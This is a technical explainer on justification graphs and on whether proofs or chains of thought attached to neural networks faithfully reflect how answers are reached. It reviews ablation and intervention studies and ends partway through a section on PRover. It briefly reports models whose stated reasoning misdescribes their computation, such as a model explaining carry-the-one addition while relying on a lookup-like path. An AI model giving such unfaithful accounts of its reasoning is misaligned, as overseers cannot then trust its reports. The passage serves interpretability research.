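# Attaching explicit premises and support to neural reasoning

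## What a justification structure is, and when it is faithful

A justification structure is an explicit record of which statements support which, such as a line-by-line proof or a diagram with arrows running from reasons to conclusions. Neural networks do not produce such records by default. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, but it does not require the network to record what supports each output. Researchers have therefore built systems that attach a justification structure to a network's answer, hoping for answers that are more accurate, that agree with one another, or that a person can check. Whether the attached structure has anything to do with how the network reached its answer is a separate and harder question.

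### A pipe, four facts and two steps

Suppose that a system receives four facts: the pipe is copper, copper is a metal, metals conduct electricity, and the pipe is painted green. The question is whether the pipe conducts electricity. The answer is yes, and it takes two steps to get there:

```
the pipe is copper ──┐
                     ├─► the pipe is metal ─────────┐
copper is a metal ───┘                              ├─► the pipe conducts
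                        metals conduct electricity ─┘   electricity

the pipe is painted green   (supports nothing)
```

In a justification graph, the nodes are statements and each edge shows that one statement supports another. A premise is any statement that supports another, so "the pipe is metal" can be the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next.

Each arrow in the drawing starts from two statements at once. An ordinary edge joins one node to one other node, so two ordinary edges into "the pipe is metal" would suggest that each premise is a reason by itself. Since "copper is a metal" alone gives no information about the pipe, the two premises need one shared edge, called a hyperedge. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) defines a hyperedge as a pair (S, d), where S is a set of statements and d is the single statement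 they support. It calls the edge sound when S entails d, meaning that d must be true if every statement in S is true.

Suppose we add a fifth fact, that an electrician measured a current flowing through the pipe. This is a second reason for the same conclusion, so it gets its own hyperedge. Argumentation theorists call premises that work together "linked" and reasons that work separately "convergent". ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* gives the philosopher Douglas Walton's test for distinguishing them: one false premise defeats a linked argument, while an opponent must answer convergent reasons one at a time. If the pipe turns out to be plastic, the argument from copper fails, but the electrician's measurement still supports the conclusion. A graph with only ordinary edges does not record which premises work together, so it cannot show which arguments survive when a premise turns out to be false.

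A support set is a set of premises that together suffice for a statement, but would not if any one were removed. For example, {the pipe is metal, metals conduct electricity} is a support set for the statement that the pipe conducts electricity. Adding the fact that the pipe is painted green would stop it from being a support set, because that fact isn't needed. The three facts that don't mention paint form another support set for the same conclusion, one step further back. In description logics (formal languages for defining and classifying concepts), a minimal set of given sentences like this is called a "justification". Alrabbaa and colleagues point out that a conclusion can have exponentially many justifications, and that a reader may not see why the conclusion follows from one, since it leaves out the intermediate steps.

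The contents of a support set depend on what we take for granted. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) apply the same minimality condition to a language model's written reasoning, but they take the question as available to every step and count only earlier steps as support. If the question states the four facts, then under their definition the support set of "the pipe is metal" is empty, and the support set of the final answer contains only "the pipe is metal".

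The steps form a chain when each conclusion is used only in the next step, as in the two steps about the pipe. The pipe graph is also a tree, because every statement reaches the final conclusion by exactly one path. Suppose the final conclusion is instead that the pipe conducts both electricity and heat, and we add the premise that metals conduct heat. "The pipe is metal" is then used twice and reaches the final conclusion by two paths, so the graph, which now has eight nodes, is no longer a tree. Turning it into a tree requires writing "the pipe is metal" and its two premises a second time, which brings the total to eleven nodes. Both versions are acyclic, meaning that no path leads from a statement back to itself. This rules out arguing that the pipe conducts because it is metal and is metal because it conducts. Trees can be larger because they repeat statements, but the smallest one is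 easier to find. Alrabbaa and colleagues found that a greedy, shortest-path style of algorithm finds the smallest tree-shaped proof, whereas finding the smallest proof that may reuse its conclusions is NP-complete even in favourable cases, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

### Transformers and the chain of thought

Most of the systems that later sections describe are transformers, the type of neural network behind present language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Each layer recomputes these vectors, using self-attention to move information between positions. Position i computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from its vector. It then receives a weighted average of the values from other positions, where the weight on position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)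 and d is the number of entries in each key vector. The position where the answer "yes" will appear may put a large weight on "copper" and a small one on "green". But a word that merely tends to accompany the answer can also receive a large weight, so a large weight does not make "copper" a premise.

A language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that assigns a probability to every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, with each position attending only to itself and earlier positions. The reasoning steps it writes before its answer are its chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, works out √169 = 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.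 The final answer can draw on the written 13, but it can also draw directly on the question, because both are in the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written chain.

### Four ways to attach a structure

A designer can use graph attention to restrict what the network attends to. In the pipe graph, the node for "the pipe is metal" can then attend only to "the pipe is copper" and "copper is a metal". This controls where information can travel within the restricted layers, but not what the network does with it.

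Another approach is to predict the structure alongside the answer. The network has two outputs, the word "yes" and the graph, and training rewards it for getting each right, but nothing forces either to depend on the other. The network could answer "yes" from the word "copper" alone and still output a good proof. Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020), in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, found enough systems with separate modules for the explanation and the answer to give them their own symbol in their classification.

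The connection is tighter when the system computes the answer from the structure. The system first selects or writes the steps, and a second procedure then derives the answer from those steps alone. If the step about metals is removed, the procedure no longer answers "yes". Even here, the choice of steps can have causes that the steps do not record. A network that is already likely to answer "yes" may pick facts because they yield that answer.

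Finally, one can leave the model unchanged and recover the structure from its written reasoning by working out which earlier sentences each sentence depends on. The resulting graph describes the text, but not necessarily the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against trusting a design because it looks transparent. They argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any explanation produced after the fact. Their cautionary example is attention, which some researchers had treated as an explanation in itself until others tested it and came to doubt that it was one.

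### Valid, plausible, consistent, faithful

A step is valid when its stated premises entail it. A reader can check this by applying logic to the text, without access to the model. A valid step can have false premises, as in "the pipe is metal, metals do not conduct, so the pipe does not conduct."

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. "Copper wires carry the current in most houses, so this copper pipe will conduct" convinces most readers, though the premise is about wires, not pipes. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg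 also hold that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because they don't know how the model works and would not need the explanation if they did.

Consistency is agreement among a model's answers, or between an answer and its stated support. A model is inconsistent if it answers "yes" both to "does the pipe conduct electricity?" and to "is the pipe an electrical insulator?" It is also inconsistent if it writes out the two-step proof and then answers "no".

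A structure is faithful when it matches what the model's answer depends on. Faithfulness is the only one of the four that concerns the model's workings, and a structure can have either faithfulness or validity without the other. For example, a model might answer "yes" because the pipe is green, write "the pipe is painted green, so it conducts", and switch to "no" when the paint is red. Its explanation is faithful even though its reasoning is bad. Barez and colleagues list four conditions that they call jointly necessary for a faithful chain of thought: each step must be causally relevant to the answer, the answer must causally depend on the steps, the account must be complete, and the reasoning must be sound. Yet they grant that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. Leaving soundness out seems better, because someone looking for faults needs explanations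 that expose bad reasons.

A valid structure can also be unfaithful. Suppose the model answers "yes" and produces the two-step proof. We then replace the third fact with "metals do not conduct electricity" and ask the model to reason from the facts as given. The pipe is still metal, so the answer should now be "no". If the model still answers "yes", its answer did not depend on the premise about metals. The most likely explanation is that it learned in training that copper conducts and inferred "yes" directly from "copper". The original proof was valid, but it misdescribed what the answer depended on. Barez and colleagues use the same check more generally, treating a statement as irrelevant to the answer if negating it leaves the answer unchanged.

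Language models sometimes fail in this way. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) a premise and then a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. When the premise repeated common knowledge, accuracy ran from 90% to 100%. When it contradicted common knowledge (excessive rain makes deserts expand; does excessive rain promote the growth of cacti?), accuracy fell to near 50%, the level of guessing, and the answers sometimes followed the models' stored knowledge and sometimes the prompt. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't show how common the failure is now. A model may also fail the test because it takes "metals do not conduct" for a mistake and corrects it. If it writes that it is setting the premise aside, its explanation of its "yes" is honest.

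Simple addition provides a more thoroughly documented case. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but the explanation omits the lookup table.

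### Reading the text, or changing it

The quickest way to judge a chain of thought is to check whether the steps follow from the question and the answer follows from the steps. The alternative is an intervention, which means changing a premise, a step or an internal state to see whether the answer changes too. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) compare the two in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, using a task small enough to leave little room for argument. They trained three-layer transformers to evaluate expressions of the form a × b − c in modulo-97 arithmetic, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and to write one intermediate step. For 2 × 9 − 19, the correct chain is 18 − 19, then 96.

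A model can produce that chain in two ways. It can compute the answer from the written step (stepwise reasoning), or it can ignore the step and compute the answer from the original expression (skip-step reasoning). Both produce the same text, so reading it can't show which one the model used. Changing the 18 in the written step to 30 reveals the difference, because a stepwise model then answers 30 − 19 = 11, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

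The paper found both kinds. Models trained on clean or nearly clean data reasoned stepwise, but they switched to skipping once the errors in the training chains' intermediate steps passed a threshold. The stepwise reasoning on clean data is a little surprising, since either method would have fitted those data perfectly. The paper attributes it to a bias in training towards simpler rules, because the written step leaves one operation to do and the original expression leaves two. These are toy models, and the thresholds may not carry over to large ones, but a coherent chain is compatible with a model of any size never using it.

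Coherence is still a useful test, because incoherence is a warning sign that can be found without an experiment. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, require both coherence and causal influence. A model's reasoning and answer must take the same position (or the model must explain the change), and reasoning inserted into the model's output must affect what follows. Of the outputs they collected from twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% failed, mostly on the first requirement. Researchers still need to intervene even when they can look inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured how much the internal concepts engaged by a chain of thought overlap with those engaged by the model's direct answer, then removed the shared concepts to see how much the answer's probability dropped. The amount of overlap did not reliably predict the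 drop.

An unchanged answer after an intervention counts against the stated structure only when that structure shows no other support for the answer. In the version of the pipe example that includes the electrician's measurement, a model may use both the measurement and the premise that metals conduct. If we deny that premise, the model may properly keep answering "yes", because the measurement still supports that answer.

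The same complication can make two standard measures of faithfulness disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare them in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Sufficiency is the drop in the probability of the model's original answer when the model sees only the facts that the explanation cites instead of the full input, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model sees everything except those facts, and a large drop is good. An explanation that cites only the electrician's measurement could score almost perfectly on sufficiency and close to zero on comprehensiveness, because the model could still reach its answer through the copper argument. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to whether an explanation is taken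 to claim that the cited facts are enough for the answer or that the model would not give the answer without them.

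## Graph attention over premises, and what happens when the graph is removed

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced graph attention, in which each node draws only on its neighbours. It was designed for data that already come as graphs, such as papers that cite one another. Other researchers then applied it to question answering, with clauses, names or concepts as the nodes, hoping the network would reason along the edges. From 2020 on, several groups tested whether it did by removing the graph, scrambling it, or replacing the network with a much simpler one. The scores from those years are outdated because the language models involved (mostly BERT and RoBERTa) are far smaller than present ones, but the tests apply to any system that adds a graph to a network.

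### From scores to weights

Each node i has a vector hᵢ, which might encode the sentence "the pipe is metal". A graph-attention layer computes a new vector for every node in three steps:

```
score     eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a · [W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] )      for each neighbour j of i
weight    αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)              k runs over the neighbours of i
update    hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ )                    j runs over the neighbours of i
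```

Training sets the matrix W and the vector a. The double bar joins two vectors end to end, LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and σ is another nonlinear function. The score measures how relevant neighbour j is to node i. The second line, a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add to 1. The third line uses those weights to average the neighbours' transformed vectors. Veličković and colleagues also count each node as its own neighbour and run several copies of the attention, called heads, in parallel, but the example below ignores both.

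Suppose "the pipe is metal" has three neighbours: "the pipe is copper" with a score of 2, "the pipe is painted green" with 1, and "copper is a metal" with 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Deleting the edge to the paint node leaves exponentials that add up to 8.389, and the remaining weights become 0.881 and 0.119. The scores haven't changed, and the paint node's weight is split between the other two in proportion to their existing weights, so the first still has about 7.4 times the weight of the third. If the three transformed vectors were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the weighted average would fall from 14.2 to 12.4.

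Even without the premise about paint, the attention weights are a poor measure of support. "Copper is a metal" gets a weight of only 0.119, yet the step fails without it. Softmax divides a fixed total among the neighbours, so it can't give full weight to each of several premises that are all needed. Graph attention also uses ordinary edges, each joining two nodes, so the graph doesn't show that the two facts about copper are parts of one reason.

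Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a further limitation in the score. If we split the vector a into halves a₁ and a₂, the score becomes LeakyReLU(a₁·W hᵢ + a₂·W hⱼ). Only the second term depends on the neighbour, and it is the same for every node i. Since LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, all nodes rank their shared neighbours identically. Suppose both conclusions in the pipe example have "the pipe is copper" and "metals conduct electricity" as neighbours. If the fact about copper gets more weight in the step to "the pipe is metal", it must also get more weight in the step to "the pipe conducts electricity", even though that step needs the fact about metals.

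Their fix, GATv2, changes the order of operations to eᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU(W [hᵢ ‖ hⱼ]), so the two vectors mix before the nonlinear step. Brody and colleagues tested both versions on an artificial task in which each node must find the one neighbour that shares its label and copy that neighbour's value. With one head, the original layer could not fit even the training examples. GATv2 scored 100% on both the training and test examples.

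### Cutting an exam question into a graph

The Discourse-Aware Graph Network (DAGN) applies a similar layer to arguments in ordinary prose. *Discourse-Aware Graph Networks for Textual Logical Reasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends a 2021 version of DAGN and tests the extended version on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ReClor has 6,138 questions adapted from tests such as the GMAT and LSAT, and LogiQA has 8,678 from China's civil service examinations. A typical question gives a short argument and asks for its hidden assumption or its flaw.

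DAGN first cuts the text at every punctuation mark and at every connective on a fixed list that includes "because", "if", "therefore" and "although". The pieces, roughly clauses, become the nodes. The two pieces on either side of a cut get an edge, of one type for a connective and another for punctuation. When a comma and a connective fall together, the connective decides the type. These edges stay within the passage, or within the question and answer option. A third type of edge joins a piece of the passage to a piece of the question or option when both contain the same recurring term. One of the paper's examples, with its clauses shortened, looks like this:

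```
passage   [a signal in an analog system ...] ──while──── [digital systems cannot produce ...]
                        │                                               │
                    "signal"                                   "digital systems"
                        │                                               │
option    [error cannot occur in ...] ───────because──── [digital systems are the best ...]
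```

A procedure called edge reasoning then adds longer links. DAGN stores each type of edge as a table with a 1 wherever two pieces are joined, and mixes the tables using learned weights. Multiplying two such mixtures gives a large entry for a pair of pieces when a two-step route connects them. For example, a "while" edge followed by a shared-term edge connects the clause about analog systems to "digital systems are the best." If the first mixture gives connective edges a weight of 0.6 and the second gives shared-term edges 0.5, this route contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. That is above the threshold of 0.25, so DAGN adds a direct edge between the two clauses, which lets information pass between them in one layer instead of two.

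The layer that passes information along these edges is simpler than the one in the equations above. It computes a single weight between 0 and 1 for each piece from that piece's own vector, and uses that weight for every neighbour. DAGN then adds the result to RoBERTa's word vectors and scores each answer option from the sum. The text can therefore affect the scores without going through the graph.

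| System | ReClor test accuracy (%) | LogiQA test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 55.6 | 35.33 |
| DAGN | 61.0 | 42.09 |
| DAGN without edge reasoning | 59.8 | – |
| DAGN with a single type of edge | 57.7 | – |
| DAGN with every pair of nodes joined | 56.1 | – |
| DAGN with random edges | 55.9 | – |
| DAGN without the graph layers | 52.0 | – |

Guessing would score 25% on either test. DAGN came close to the human score of 63% on ReClor but scored far below the human 86% on LogiQA. Its gain on ReClor was largest on the questions that Huang and colleagues list as hard, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 46.8%.

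The DAGN ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) cover only ReClor. The stripped-down system in the last row scores 9 points below DAGN, but it also scores below RoBERTa alone, so something other than the missing graph must have hurt it. The 5.4-point gap between DAGN and RoBERTa alone is a fairer estimate of the graph's contribution. The 1.2-point gain from edge reasoning could be chance, since a score near 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and removing edge reasoning made no difference on the development set.

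With random edges, almost all of the gain disappears, so the placement of the edges seems to matter for accuracy. The version with every pair joined is weaker evidence than it looks. Each node weights all its neighbours equally, so joining every pair gives every node nearly the same average, and the clauses lose their distinct contexts. A network that could set different weights for each node might have done better.

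DAGN's graph is also not a justification graph, since it does not record which clause supports which. Its edges have no direction, and "because" and "although" produce the same edge type. The ablations do not show that the answer to a particular question depended on the edges that represent its argument. Testing that would require deleting, say, the "because" edge from the trained network's input and checking whether its answer changes.

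### Removing the graph from HotpotQA

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks which river is beside the hotel where Rand Paul held an event for his 2016 presidential campaign. The hotel's name, the Galt House in Louisville, is in one paragraph, and its location on the Ohio River is in another. Many systems for such questions built a graph of the names in the text and passed information along its edges. In *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) rebuilt one of these systems, the Dynamically Fused Graph Network, and then removed the graph.

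Shao and colleagues' system first selects up to three of the ten paragraphs that come with each question. A RoBERTa encoder turns the text into vectors, a block of graph layers updates the vectors of names in the text, and a final layer predicts the answer together with the sentences that support it. Two names share an edge if they are spelled the same or appear in the same sentence. To remove the graph, they skipped the whole block and fed the encoder's output straight into the final layer. They measured joint exact match, the percentage of questions for which both the answer and the set of supporting sentences are exactly right.

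The graph block helped only when the encoder could not adapt to the task. With the encoder frozen and only the layers above it trained, the system scored 36.45 with the graph and 32.26 without it. When the encoder was trained as well, the scores were 45.91 with the graph and 45.98 without it.

Even the gain with the frozen encoder owed little to the edges. Shao and colleagues replaced the graph block with other modules and got these scores:

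| Module on top of the frozen encoder | Joint exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 32.26 |
| Self-attention among all names | 35.41 |
| Graph attention among linked names | 35.79 |
| Two transformer layers over the text, with no graph | 36.23 |
| The full graph block | 36.45 |

Restricting attention to linked names added 0.38 points. Two ordinary transformer layers produced nearly all of the full block's 4.19-point gain, so most of the benefit came from having more trainable attention layers.

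In the equations for graph attention, the graph only determines which neighbours the sums run over. In a fully connected graph, every node is a neighbour, so each node takes a weighted average over all of them, which is self-attention. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (2024) defines a self-attention block as a masked attention block with an empty mask, where a mask is a table of the pairs that may not attend to each other. Some researchers have since put such masks inside language models. Transformers usually compute the score as a product of a query and a key instead of using the vector *a* and LeakyReLU, but this changes how a node ranks the others, not which ones it can draw on.

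Deleting an edge has the same effect as setting its score to minus infinity, and self-attention can learn a score low enough to have almost the same effect. If training pushed the score of the green paint down to −5, its weight would be 0.0008. The network might therefore learn from examples what the graph supplies in advance. Shao and colleagues found heads in the pre-trained encoder that already linked names to one another. They also found heads that linked pronouns to the people they refer to and occupations to the people who hold them, links that a graph of names doesn't include.

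In *Graph Attention with Hierarchies for Multi-hop Question Answering*, He, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2023) call the graph crucial to the performance of a later HotpotQA system. That graph's nodes include whole paragraphs and sentences as well as names, and Shao and colleagues did not test a graph of this kind. He and colleagues also point out that attention between all the words of many documents soon requires too much computation, and a graph reduces the need for it. HotpotQA may, however, be too easy to show what a graph is good for, since a graph that connects two facts does not help with questions that need only one of them. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) cite several experiments as evidence that a significant part of the accuracy on such benchmarks comes from pattern matching and single-step reasoning.

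Shao and colleagues tested whether a network needs the graph. Their experiment shows less about whether the network's reasoning follows the graph, because they compared separately trained networks, which can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The network with the graph may well have used it. But if the same system scores as well without a graph, its accuracy is no evidence that it reasons along one.

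### Scrambling a graph of background knowledge

A more direct test keeps the trained network fixed and changes the graph it receives. Raman, Chan and colleagues did this with systems that answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge. Its nodes are concepts and its edges are labelled relations, as in "child, at location, classroom". For each question, the systems select the part of ConceptNet that contains the concepts in the question and answer. They combine a vector computed from this subgraph with one computed from the text, and some present the path with the most attention as an explanation of the answer.

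*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) trained two such systems, froze them, and then altered ConceptNet in four ways. One method replaced each relation with the least plausible alternative. Another reconnected each edge to a concept that had not been a neighbour, and a third deleted all but ten edges in the graph. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train a program to pick implausible relations that kept the system's accuracy high. The table gives the results for MHGRN, one of the two systems, on the benchmarks CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

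| What MHGRN received | CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original graph | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Least plausible relations | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Reconnected edges | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Relations chosen by the trained program | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| No graph (a separate text-only model) | 53.41 | 62.00 |

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN beat the text-only model by 6 points, and it kept almost all of that lead with nearly every edge removed. It still scored 66.40% when Raman and colleagues replaced the whole graph vector with zeros. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than the graph's content when the model answers. Training with a graph attached may, for example, have changed how the model reads the text.

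On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the three simple alterations eliminated the gain over the text-only model, so the systems did depend on the graph there. Only the trained program kept much of the gain, a little over half. Because that program searched for false graphs that still work, its success shows that such graphs exist, but not that a typical false graph would work. Raman and colleagues' summary, that extensive changes to the graph have little or no effect, fits OpenBookQA better than CommonsenseQA.

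The researchers also asked people to rate the paths that received the most attention on questions MHGRN answered correctly. One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The path was "print, antonym, handwritten" with the original graph and "print, not desires, handwritten" with the altered one. Ratings for relevance to the question and answer were low, averaging between 0.08 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both graphs on both benchmarks. The three raters agreed with one another only slightly, and their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

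The alterations are relevant to faithfulness because they are interventions on the same trained network. If accuracy on OpenBookQA holds up when every relation is replaced, then presenting a relation in a path as the reason for an answer probably misdescribes what the answer depended on. However, Raman and colleagues report accuracy, not how many individual answers changed, and a system could keep the same score while getting different questions right. They also mention a more favorable interpretation, that these systems are robust to noise and can use a small amount of good information in a bad graph.

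### A network that only counts

If the systems don't follow the meaning of a path, they may be using some cruder property of the graph. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looked for one by pruning three systems, including MHGRN and QA-GNN, which uses graph attention over ConceptNet. The pruning method pushes as many of a network's weights as possible to zero during training. All three systems kept their accuracy, even though pruning removed almost all of the layers that told the network which concept each node stands for. In QA-GNN's attention layers, it also removed most of the key and query weights, which determine how much attention each neighbour gets. The part that encodes the type of each edge, meaning its relation and the kinds of node it joins, was much harder to prune.

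They then built a replacement called Graph Soft Counter, in which each node and edge carries a single number instead of a vector. A small network converts each edge's type into a number between 0 and 1. In each of two rounds, each edge adds the number of the node it starts from to its own, and each node's number becomes the sum of its incoming edges. The central node stands for the question and one answer option. Suppose it has two incoming edges worth 0.5 each, and one of them starts at a concept with a single incoming edge worth 0.8. Ignoring the real graph's reverse edges, the central node ends at 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.8. The system adds this number to a score that RoBERTa computes from the text, and chooses the option with the highest total.

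The counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. On Wang and colleagues' test split of CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa alone scored 68.69%, QA-GNN 73.41% and the counter 74.48%. On OpenBookQA the three scores were 64.80%, 67.80% and 70.33%. A cruder version counted how often each edge type, or each pair of consecutive edge types, occurred in the graph and gave the totals to a small network. It had no information about which concepts the edges joined, but still scored 74.13% on CommonsenseQA.

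The counter's success shows that these benchmarks do not require anything better than counting, so a good score on them is not evidence of step-by-step reasoning over the graph. It does not prove that the larger systems also count. The pruning results are more direct evidence about those systems, but pruning happens during training, and the pruned networks may work differently from the originals. Wang and colleagues also cite the overlap in correct predictions, where the counter agrees most with QA-GNN, then with MHGRN, and least with plain RoBERTa. The accuracies of these three systems follow the same order, and more accurate systems would tend to share more correct answers anyway.

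However, the counter shows that an explanation can be faithful even when the reason behind the score is poor. Anyone can print the number on every edge and trace exactly how the graph contributed to the score, but the trace is just a tally of connections. Many links between the words of a question and the words of an answer often suggest that the answer is right, but they don't entail it.

### Grading long chains of thought

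Current work also uses graph attention to judge reasoning that a language model has already written. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) turns a long chain of thought into a graph and trains a GATv2 network that uses the graph to predict whether the final answer is correct. The graph plays no part in producing the answer.

The system starts a new step at words such as "So", "Wait" and "Actually". A separate classifier, trained to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another, then finds each step's parents. Other systems use a language model for this, which takes more computation. The candidates are recent steps on the same branch of reasoning, earlier steps where the reasoning branched, and steps that nothing has yet followed up. The classifier takes each candidate together with the steps just before it, up to five steps in total, and compares them with the new step. A score above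 0.7 can produce an edge, with at most three entailment edges and two contradiction edges per step. Each node also receives an embedding, a vector that summarises the step's content.

Jaulmes and Alam collected 8,000 chains from three open models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. They compared LCoT-GV with LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that uses a language model to arrange the steps in a tree, and with a classifier that uses only the chain's length. The comparison covers two of the models, and each cell below gives the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B first and QwQ-32B second.

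| Benchmark | Length alone (%) | LCoT2Tree (%) | LCoT-GV (%) | LCoT-GV minus LCoT2Tree (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.59 / 78.30 | 82.21 / 80.05 | 88.79 / 88.77 | +6.58 / +8.72 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.08 / 62.09 | 70.37 / 68.55 | 76.82 / 79.85 | +6.45 / +11.30 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 59.95 / 58.00 | 72.41 / 72.59 | 65.42 / 72.40 | −6.99 / −0.19 |
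| MATH (mathematics) | 74.13 / 75.82 | 80.81 / 77.63 | 69.92 / 70.64 | −10.89 / −6.99 |

Jaulmes and Alam attribute the losses to language models' difficulty with mathematical inference, which makes the entailment edges less reliable. On MATH, chain length alone was a better guide than the graph. They report an overall average of 76.58% for LCoT-GV and 74.68% for LCoT2Tree, but the plain average of LCoT2Tree's eight figures in the table is 75.58%, which would reduce LCoT-GV's lead from 1.9 points to 1.0.

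Replacing the embeddings with structural features, such as a step's number of parents and children and its position in the chain, cut average accuracy from 75–78% to 53–55%. Accuracy stayed clearly above guessing only on LiveCodeBench, at 66–70%. Jaulmes and Alam conclude that the content of the steps accounts for most of their system's success. But the structural version also did far worse than the length classifier, with 47.77% against 74.13% on MATH for the first model. Length is itself a structural property, so the network seems to have made poor use of the structure it had. The result therefore does not show that an argument's structure is uninformative about whether its answer is right.

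The network also learns to predict whether the answer is right, not whether the steps are valid. Its training data labels a chain correct if the answer is right, even when a step is wrong. The system recovers the graph's edges from the text alone, so they may not match how the model reached its answer.

The ablations don't show how much the edges help, even with prediction. Removing the contradiction edges lowered average accuracy by 0.16 to 2.42 points, depending on which model wrote the chains. No reported variant keeps the embeddings but removes all the edges, which is the test Shao and colleagues ran on HotpotQA. A classifier given the same embeddings without a graph might do nearly as well.

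## Proofs predicted beside the answer, and proofs that produce it

Graph attention starts from a supplied graph. From 2020 on, several groups instead trained transformers to output a graph, a proof that accompanies the answer. Some of these systems predict the answer and the proof separately, while others derive the answer from the proof. The scores date from 2020 to 2022 and are as outdated as those for graph attention, but the difference between the two designs does not depend on the model's age or size.

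### Facts and rules in English

Most of these systems use a task called RuleTaker. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated small sets of facts and if-then rules by computer, derived everything that follows from them, and turned the result into simple English. Each example also has a statement to judge. One example, with some rules reworded, includes these sentences:

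```
facts   Bob is big.   Bob is round.

rules   Big people are rough.
        Rough people are green.
        People who are both big and round are blue.
        People who are both young and round are kind.
```

"Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, therefore rough, and therefore green. The proof applies two rules, so its depth is 2. A true statement at depth 0 is one of the given facts. "Bob is kind" is false because nothing shows that Bob is young, and under the task's closed-world assumption, any statement that can't be proved counts as false.

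Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa to output only "true" or "false". After training on questions up to depth 3, it scored 98.9% on a test set with depths up to 5, where guessing would score 50%. When trained only on depth 0, it scored 53.5%. They claim only that the network reproduces the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and leave open whether it is reasoning.

### Three predictions from one encoder

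*PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) kept this classifier and added a proof, predicted along with the answer. A single RoBERTa encoder reads the facts, rules and statement, and three small modules use its output vectors. The answer module takes one vector that summarises the whole input and predicts "true" or "false". The node module averages the word vectors within each fact or rule and predicts whether that sentence belongs in the proof. The edge module takes each ordered pair of sentences, concatenates their vectors tᵢ and tⱼ with the difference tⱼ − tᵢ, and predicts whether an edge runs from the first to the second. An extra node represents "negation as failure", the step of treating "Bob is not kind" as true because "Bob is kind" has no proof.

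The proofs of "Bob is green" and "Bob is blue" look like this:

```
Bob is big ────► Big people are rough ────► Rough people are green

Bob is round ──┐
               ├─► People who are both big and round are blue
Bob is big ────┘
```

A rule node acts as a hyperedge, because the edges into it represent conditions that must all hold for the rule to apply. However, PRover's graph omits intermediate conclusions such as "Bob is rough". A rule that the proof uses twice is still one node, so two rules can have edges to each other.

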